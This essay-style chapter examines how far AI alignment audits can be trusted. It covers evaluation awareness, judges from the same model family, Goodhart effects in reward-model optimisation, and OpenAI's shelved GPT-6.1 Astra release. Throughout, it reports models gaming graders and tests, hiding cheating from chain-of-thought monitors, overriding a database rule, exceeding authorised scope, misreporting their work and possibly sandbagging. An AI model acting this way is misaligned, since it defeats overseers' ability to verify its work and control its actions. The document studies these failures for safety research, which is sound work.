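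### What happens when researchers suppress the awareness

Evaluation awareness would do little harm if models behaved the same way with and without it. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for reporting how common awareness is while giving little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

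Comparing aware sessions with unaware ones wouldn't show whether awareness itself changes a model's behavior. The scenarios that look most like tests are often the most extreme, and a model might behave differently in them because they are extreme. Researchers need to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

Anthropic used the steering method described in the previous section to suppress Opus 4.8's internal representations of being in a test, then measured its behaviour again. The model cooperated with misuse moderately more often, with similar increases in unprompted deception, omissions of important facts and reasoning that didn't match its output. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness may make the model modestly more honest, forthright and thorough. If so, the model's ordinary audit scores are somewhat better than they would be if it believed the situation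 was real.

However, steering in any direction can disturb a model, so Anthropic also suppressed unrelated directions as a control. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as suppressing the relevant directions did. A drop in such remarks therefore doesn't prove that the researchers removed the model's awareness of being tested, and the worse behaviour may be partly a side effect of steering.

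A larger set of controls could separate the two explanations. If suppressing awareness raised the deception score by 0.2, while twenty meaningless vectors of equal strength each raised it by at most 0.05, lost awareness would be the likely cause. If some of the meaningless vectors raised the score by 0.3, the experiment would not show whether awareness mattered. Until someone runs these controls, the size of the correction is unknown, and the audit scores should count as optimistic.

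### Judges from the same family

In June 2026, a critic of the Opus 4.8 card questioned the construct validity of Anthropic's assessment, citing evaluation awareness. The critic also argued that the judges and investigators are too similar to the model they assess, and that monitors that read a model's reasoning miss whatever doesn't appear in the text.

Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts of its successor, Opus 4.8, and scored a further test of how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 was one of the two investigators. Models from one company share training methods and probably some mistakes, so their agreement that a model behaved well may reflect those similarities.

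Anthropic has cross-checks for this. It reached the same conclusions about Mythos Preview with each of two investigator models. *Section 4b*, a summary of a later part of the same card, reports that Anthropic also tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, showed clear favouritism.

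A bias close to 0.2 would matter, since a score of 1.4 is only 0.4 above the minimum. It would mostly cancel out in comparisons between Claude models but could distort a comparison with another company's model. The critic's more important reply is that the test detects only favouritism triggered by a label. A judge that doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct will overlook it in any model's transcripts. To find such gaps, Anthropic could have people or another company's model regrade a random sample of transcripts.

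Anthropic asked Mythos 5, a model from the same family as Opus 5, whether a draft of the Opus 5 assessment was fair, and gave it access to internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortcomings. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports suggested that it may pass on their claims without checking them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and called the review broadly reasonable. The review is evidence that a Claude judge won't simply approve of Claude, but people at Anthropic already knew about both faults, so it doesn't show that the judge would notice a problem nobody there had thought of.

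Anthropic's own data give good support to the objection about reasoning text. In one task, a security rule stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. In its visible reasoning, the model considered working around the rule or handing the job back to the user, and it chose the workaround. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to examine the moment just before the model acted. The translation suggested that the model thought the user had approved the deletion, which the user had never done. A judge reading the transcript can see the forbidden deletion but not this apparent cause. Anthropic found a similar gap between text and activations in models' awareness of graders during training.

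Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is poor at following instructions about what its reasoning should include or leave out, so it probably can't disguise its reasoning at will. That reduces the risk of deliberate concealment, but it doesn't address reasoning the model never writes down.

### Checking the scores against later behaviour

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models, which provides some evidence of how well the audit scores predict behaviour. Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, about as often as Mythos 5 did. The audit had ranked Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour in general, but slightly behind it for ignoring explicit constraints. The score for ignoring constraints was therefore closer to the observed behaviour than the overall score was. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence,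 but it suggests that customers should look up the dimension closest to their own concerns.

Early users gave mixed reports. They sometimes found Opus 5 condescending, and the audit had found this too. They also complained that it invented data and made confident claims it later retracted. In the audit, Opus 5 had misled users about as often as other recent models, or less often. Anthropic now plans new measures of overconfidence.

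The most serious check on the audit scores came in July and August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions by its models during cybersecurity evaluations. Rare, serious misconduct can easily be absent from 3,200 sessions, as it can from the invoice agent's 3,000 clean payments, so these incidents don't prove that the scores were wrong. Even if the audit had included one such case and the judge had scored it 10, the average would have risen by only about 0.003, far less than the width of the error bars.

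The conditions also differed. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the operator asks the model to attack something, and the model has to stay within the permitted targets. Recognizing the test could even make behaviour worse, because a model that treats every system it can reach as simulated may be less careful about which ones it attacks. An audit made up mostly of other situations doesn't clearly predict behaviour in this one.

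For the same reasons, the incidents can't confirm the scores. To check whether misconduct was as rare as a low average score suggests, Anthropic would need to know how many comparable opportunities the models had and how many violations went unnoticed. There are also too few incidents to show whether models with better scores cause fewer of them.

The incidents do weaken the broader claim that Anthropic's tests and precautions cover the situations in which its models could do serious harm. Anthropic drew that conclusion itself when it changed its rating to "low". It has since added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. This should make the tests more relevant, but a good score on those scenarios will not be independent evidence, because Anthropic chose them after it knew what had gone wrong.

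A proper test of whether better scores mean fewer violations would require data from a lot of ordinary use. Suppose one model circumvents a restriction in one out of 10,000 outputs and a better-scoring model does so in one out of 20,000. Anthropic would need to monitor about 470,000 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A company that uses its own models heavily could plausibly collect that many. It would also have to check that its monitors catch the same share of both models' violations, since a model that hides its violations better would otherwise appear to commit fewer.

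## What happens when a model is trained on the measure

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says that none of its alignment evaluations, apart from its review of the training itself, use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the model's training. It keeps them separate because overlap could make the results less reliable. A model trained on a test may score better on it without improving in any other way.

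The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. This observation became known as Goodhart's law. In AI development, it applies to any score that developers train a model to raise or use to choose between models.

### Four ways a score can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Here is each one with an invented example about a trust score for invoice agents:

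- Regressional: the score is an imperfect measure, so the agents with the highest scores are partly just lucky. An agent may score 0.95 because it happened to get easy bills that month.
- Extremal: the score works in the usual range and fails outside it. Agents that ask for confirmation more often make fewer bad payments, until one asks about every bill and the reviewers start approving without reading.
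- Causal: the score and trustworthiness go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Careful agents may write longer logs, yet training an agent to write longer logs doesn't make it careful.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the score on purpose. A fraudster sends dozens of small genuine bills so that the agent handling them has a high score when the large forged one arrives.

The regressional effect is the easiest to correct. Suppose the agents' true trustworthiness averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, on average half of an agent's lead over the mean score is luck, so an agent that scores 0.95 has an expected true value of 0.875. Choosing the agent with the highest score is still sensible. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because the evidence that the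 score is accurate comes from the range in which it worked.

### Training, selection and the wish to pass

Three kinds of pressure can trigger these mechanisms. The most direct is training on the score, in which a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. The model can acquire new behaviour this way.

A developer can also produce many candidate models and keep the one with the best score. This doesn't change any of the models, but the one kept is likely to be one whose score overstates its trustworthiness.

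Finally, developers who want their model to pass may keep revising and retesting it until it passes by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developer tests ten revisions, none of which improves it. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one revision passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer may honestly believe that the revision that passed fixed the problem.

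A developer's wish to pass can also affect how it words the threshold. Anthropic recently reworded its threshold for dangerous help with new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors make and use such weapons. The new wording covers models that can functionally substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments that a model fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. But readers need to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. The rewording doesn't mean that Anthropic was trying to let a model through, but the company does write the threshold that it has to stay below.

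### A rising score and a falling one

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a developer pushes that score higher.

Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

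To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model. They started from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the optimised model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the optimised model is about 2.7 times as likely as the original to give each of its answers, it is 1. The distance d is the square root of KL.

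One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For this method KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, this works out as follows:

1. Expand the formula: R = d − 0.1d².
2. The slope is 1 − 0.2d, which is zero at d = 5. The gold score peaks there, at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.
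3. At d = 10, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so the whole gain is gone.

The table shows how many answers each distance requires, with a second, worse proxy for comparison.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | Gold score, b = 0.1 | Gold score, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 148 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −15 |

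With the better proxy, the gold score peaks at more answers than anyone could sample, but with the worse one it peaks at 148. A developer who sampled more than that would make the model worse while the proxy score improved. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to earn more reward, follows a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b ln d). Reinforcement learning needs a larger d for the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods.

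Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early. Starting with a larger language model didn't make the problem worse, although the larger model had less to gain from the training.

Regressional error can't explain the decline by itself, because under the bell-curve assumptions above, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism. For example, longer answers may be better among those in the proxy's training data, but optimisation can push length beyond the point where it helps. They considered their models too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the curves may not hold for more capable ones. Their gold standard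 was also a model, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large errors are (the tails of the error distribution). A trust score that is usually off by a few points but occasionally gives an untrustworthy system full marks is therefore more dangerous to optimise than its average error suggests.

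Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Under their theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

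σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt, and σ the spread of the true scores. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling.

More data raises the ceiling very slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the most favourable value, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is 5.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling to 5.6σ, an increase of about 8%. The theory assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, which won't be exactly true of real answers. But when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 verdicts from a large reward model, a curve of the predicted shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

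### Penalising suspicious reasoning

A monitor's verdict can also become the training target. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using models that write out a chain of thought.

The first monitor had no influence on the reward. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model on coding tasks, GPT-4o checked the model's work for cheating, such as getting tests to pass without doing the job. Two kinds of cheating were so uniform that a simple text search could find them afterwards, so the monitor's results could be compared with the search results. The monitor caught 95% of these cases when it saw the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

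For the next experiment, they trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although they had told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. This measure didn't depend on the monitor, but it left out other ways to cheat, so the true rate may have been somewhat higher. Without any penalty, the model cheated more as training went on. A monitor that read only its reasoning caught nearly all of this cheating, because the model stated its plans openly.

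Baker and colleagues then made the monitor part of the reward, so that suspicious reasoning lowered the model's reward. At first, the model became more capable and cheated no more than it did without the penalty. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) concludes that the penalty doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

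The monitor's alarm rate is then a misleading measure of progress. In an invented example, a model cheats in 20% of its tasks and the monitor catches 95% of the cases, so it raises an alarm in 19% of tasks. After training with the penalty, the model cheats in 15% of tasks and the monitor catches 5% of the cases. Alarms have fallen by 96%, to less than 1% of tasks, so a developer who saw only the alarms would think the problem was nearly solved, but cheating has fallen by only a quarter.

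*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the result on open models with two sets of tasks, one that has an honest solution and one where only cheating earns the reward. The trained models kept cheating while producing reasoning that looked harmless. Probes on their activations still had high recall after the text monitor had failed. This qualifies the original finding, because activations can still provide evidence of cheating when the reasoning text no longer does.

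However, the reward in that experiment came from the task and the text monitor, so training did not reward the models for changing what the probes measured. If a developer also penalised suspicious activations, the probes could lose their value in the same way. The same concern applies if a provider trains a model to keep its persona-vector readings low and then offers those readings to customers as evidence of good character.

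A loss of this kind may go unnoticed unless somebody tests for it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a metric for how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and warn that this property may be fragile under different training procedures. Tracking it requires tasks where the evaluator can independently check what the model did, as Baker and colleagues did by restoring the original tests.

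### Signs of grader awareness in Opus 4.8

A model can also start to reason about its grader even when training doesn't penalise its reasoning. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training, it found more mentions of graders and hidden tests than in earlier models. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model reasoned about what would please a grader, even where that differed from the task's requirements. Sometimes it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

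One task was to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. A helpful assistant would have pointed this out. Opus 4.8 instead reasoned about whether the grader's clock was set to an earlier date. In some other cases, nothing in the task stated that anyone would grade the work.

Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model didn't put into words. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's activations at 50 random points in each. One tool translated the activations into short descriptions, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader. About 5% of episodes showed grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. A second classifier found signs of exploitative awareness, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader, in about 0.5% of all sampled episodes.

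These percentages come with several caveats:

- Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates and isn't fully confident in the classifiers.
- The 5% may be too low, because the method reads only a small part of each episode.
- The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and many of these cases may be harmless.
- The activation figures are averages over training and may not describe the finished model.

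The 0.5% and 0.1% figures support Anthropic's cautious conclusion that reading the chain of thought may not be enough to monitor grader awareness. They don't show that the model hid four-fifths of its gaming, because they come from different samples, methods and definitions.

Anthropic saw no clear cases of such overt reasoning in the final model and reports that the trend didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour. Mythos Preview, which reviewed a draft of the assessment, objected that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would be good to have better measurements. At least one case also occurred outside training, during internal use. An automatic grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. The model decided that the grader was wrong and arranged its output to win approval without making those tests pass. Anthropic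 describes such attempts as very rare.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Training on a measure can also improve the property it stands for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and saw the score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that made up the score, but couldn't see the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

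The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 33%, but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't make up for a complete failure on one benchmark with success on the others.

The study used several tests, and they differed in how well Chen and colleagues protected them from these pressures:

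| Test | Role | Independent of the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Named benchmarks | The agents tried to raise these scores | No |
| Hidden benchmark | The agents never saw it, but Chen and colleagues used it to pick a method for further testing | Only for results from before that choice |
| Petri audit, main experiment | Nobody optimised it or used it to choose a method | Yes |
| Petri audit, later experiments on larger models | The agents tried to raise this score | No |

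The method that led on the named benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. This is a fair test because the hidden benchmark wasn't used to choose that method. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that scored highest on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates difficult situations to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

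These results are good evidence that the training changed more than the benchmark scores. Petri results improved as those scores rose, so the agents hadn't reached the point at which the true score starts to fall. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the variety of the benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot.

The benchmark and Petri scores still did not always agree. In a separate experiment, agents had to propose methods that a judge considered novel. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks they optimised. On Petri, the novel method for power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

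Selection also makes the best method look better than it is. Each search scored about 150 methods. If all of them were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the winner would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose best ideas scored lower than the agents' best methods. The human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents are better researchers.

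Some agents tried to exploit the same randomness. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its problem, but none of the detected cases became a reported result. The count includes only the cases the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue reward more strongly might manipulate the evaluation more.

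In the most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is also the least independent, because this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, and 65% was the best of many tries. Given how Anthropic describes the released model's training, that model probably had no such advantage, so the real gap may be wider than seven points. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether any of the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

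### Protecting the measure

The obvious remedy is to keep some tests out of training. Chen and colleagues' study shows why one held-out test may not be enough. Once a developer has used a test to choose a model, that test is no longer a fair measure of the model chosen. A developer needs one set of tests for training, another for choosing a model and a third for the final evaluation, and the sets should differ in more than wording.

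Held-out tests are hard to maintain because they become less useful with use. If a model fails the final test, its developer will want to know why. Once the developer has fixed that failure and run the same test again, the test has become part of development. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in them. And a held-out test gives no protection against a model that recognises tests in general and behaves better in them.

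Baker and colleagues suggest not applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought, so that it stays informative. The grader that sets the reward would judge only actions and results, while a separate monitor would read the reasoning and report to people. This might leave the developer with slightly weaker models or higher running costs, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax.

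The tax also includes missed cheating. If the training grader performed like OpenAI's action-only monitor, it would miss 40 of every 100 cases of those two kinds, and training would reward them. The separate monitor could find most of those 40, and people could then fix the tasks that allowed the cheating. Baker and colleagues note that even fixing tasks this way might slowly favour kinds of cheating the monitor can't detect, although they have found no evidence of this so far. The arrangement still seems clearly better than penalising the reasoning, because it preserves a source of evidence that is hard to replace.

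Developers can also update the measure during training by collecting new human judgements of the model's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k. With b = 0.1 and d = 20, four rounds add 2.8. The developer has to pay for new judgements in every round, and the updates don't remove regressional error.

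Even with these measures in place, a developer still wants its model to pass, which is the main reason to have someone else run the final test. Outside evaluators need access to the model, time before the release and the freedom to publish a bad result, all of which can work against the developer's interests. They also need their own methods and judges. In the ten-problem study, Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods, checked the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, which raises the same concern as the Claude judges in Anthropic's audits.

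The invoice company can do a small version of this itself. It could keep 200 old bills, including forgeries its accountants caught, hidden from the agent's provider. Preparing them would take a few days of staff time, and the company would have to replace any bill it later sent to the provider as an example of a mistake. If the provider reports 99% accuracy on its own tests and the agent handles 91% of the private set correctly, the company should rely on the 91% when deciding which payments the agent may make alone.

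## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release stopped by alignment tests

Developers want their models to pass alignment tests, but they sometimes conclude that a model has failed. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, as a model that could handle complex tasks with little human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because of the results of its internal alignment tests.

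### Two faults and one improvement

The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. According to Mint, it carried on with tasks without asking for permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, released only in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on reporting its work.

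Suppose the invoice agent has to pay a bill by Friday, and the manager who must approve it is on leave. An agent with the first fault approves the payment itself, through a colleague's open session. If it also has the second fault, it reports that the manager approved the payment. The false report is the bigger problem for measuring the agent, because the company may never learn there was a violation to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly justifies testing for deception on the grounds that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it.

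GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on a third measure, "model laziness", which is OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends, Jain thinks it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

If an agent can't tell technical faults from restrictions, training it to push past faults also makes it break more restrictions. Suppose that in 1,000 jobs, such an agent meets 100 faults that it should work around and 20 restrictions that it should respect. If it pushes on half the time, it abandons 50 jobs it could have finished and breaks 10 restrictions. If its developer then trains it to push on 90% of the time, it abandons only 10 of those jobs but breaks 18 restrictions. The company gets 40 more finished jobs and 8 more violations, which is a worse result overall if one violation does more harm than five unfinished jobs.

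An agent that could tell a fault from a restriction would avoid most of this trade-off. GPT-6 Astra had shown that a more capable model can also be more restrained. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software, which the models were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Making the agent more persistent therefore probably did not make the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra unavoidable, although nobody outside OpenAI can say what caused it.

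### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra give some idea of the kind of evidence behind the decision:

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a monitor that had just blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, under the usual confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

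The first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. In tests of deception, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misalignment. However, it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

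OpenAI compares each of these results with GPT-5.6 Sol's but doesn't state a pass mark. It also warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. By the 3/n rule, even 300 runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 1%.

The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores, no threshold, no size for the increase in deception and no rule for combining it with the reduction in laziness. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed no system card for the model in late November, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the page also lacked the card for a model released a week earlier. OpenAI may well have internal numerical limits. Outsiders know which way three measures moved and the decision that followed.

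### Testing possible rules against the next release

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If that training resembles the tests the model failed, OpenAI will need new tests.

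On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra as a scrapped update, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever released it. The new model's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

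That is surprising, because inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cannot have been blocking every model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on even one alignment measure, or it would have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra too. Perhaps it sets a fixed limit for each behaviour, and only the shelved model exceeded one. It may also have weighed all the results together and found one model acceptable and the other not. The public evidence fits both explanations, but any decision would have fitted the second, because OpenAI's overall judgement is unstated.

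thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The card offers some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. A score that stayed level while the model got better at recognising the test may hide a decline. How large a decline is unknown, for the same reason that the correction to Anthropic's audit scores is unknown.

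### Capability thresholds and alignment thresholds

GPT-6.2 Astra also reached higher capability levels than any model OpenAI had released before. This didn't stop its release, because OpenAI uses its two kinds of threshold for different purposes.

A capability threshold concerns what a model *could* do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels such as High and Critical for several areas of danger, and reaching a level triggers requirements. Part of the definition of Critical in cybersecurity is that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's response, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all its tool use. OpenAI released the model with those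 safeguards in place.

An alignment threshold concerns what a model *tends* to do when it has the opportunity. A model that falls short needs more training or tighter limits, or its release may be cancelled, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. After the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation, the company introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. OpenAI calls these evaluations "blocking", so they are a gate in the sense used here, although it gives no pass mark.

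Doubt also affects the two kinds of threshold differently. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model it was then developing, and that was enough for it to tighten its precautions. It based the conclusion on test results and expert opinion, and no single score would have settled the matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI built a new version of the test because it was concerned that the model had seen the material in training. An equally cautious rule for alignment would hold a model back whenever OpenAI couldn't rule out a serious tendency to misbehave. No finite set of tests can rule that out, so the rule would block every model unless OpenAI first decided how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

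To pass both gates deliberately, a model would have to look weak in one set of tests and well behaved in the other. GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI told it to. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did something similar unprompted in biology, where OpenAI's tests showed little progress but those of an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, showed large improvements. This remains a guess, because two evaluators who use different questions can disagree for more ordinary reasons. Still, a low capability score from a model with doubtful alignment deserves less weight than the same score from one that tries its best.

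The acceptable level of misalignment should also depend on capability, since the same lapse can do more harm in a more capable model. An alignment limit that was strict enough for one model may therefore be too loose for a more capable successor, even if both get the same score on the same test.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides that claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and to the assumptions it depends on. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs, so the argument would be made before the model exists.

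For the invoice agent, the overall claim might be that it can pay bills of up to 10,000 euros without individual approval. The company could support this with four smaller claims:

1. The agent rarely pays a bill that the company doesn't owe. The evidence is its results on the 200 old bills that the company kept from the provider.
2. It can pay only suppliers on an approved list, because the bank rejects any other payee.
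3. Wrong payments come to light within a day, because an accountant compares the bank's statements with the orders.
4. The company can then stop the agent before it makes many more. The evidence is a drill in which staff withdrew its permissions.

Suppose the agent starts to misreport its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The first claim becomes doubtful, because the agent may have behaved differently in the test. The third claim still holds, because the accountant works from the bank's records. If she had relied on the agent's daily summary, the third claim would have failed too, and the company would have no reason to expect to notice a bad payment. A trust score that fell from 0.93 to 0.90 would show none of this. From the safety case, the company can see which permission to withdraw and what kind of control could let it restore that permission.

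GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results were mostly level with GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more capable, and the claim that monitors would catch it misbehaving had become weaker. OpenAI tightened containment and expanded monitoring in response, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. By the same method, a safety case for the release would have to state whether the stronger safeguards make up for the weaker ones, and in which setting. For example, cutting off internet access during training doesn't protect a customer whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

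An argument of this kind still involves probabilities, even if they are unstated. If eight independent claims all have to be true and each is 95% certain, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Safeguards that back each other up can reduce the chance of failure. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same weakness defeats both. Chain-of-thought monitoring and the agent's own reports could share a weakness, because a model that conceals its intentions may get past both.

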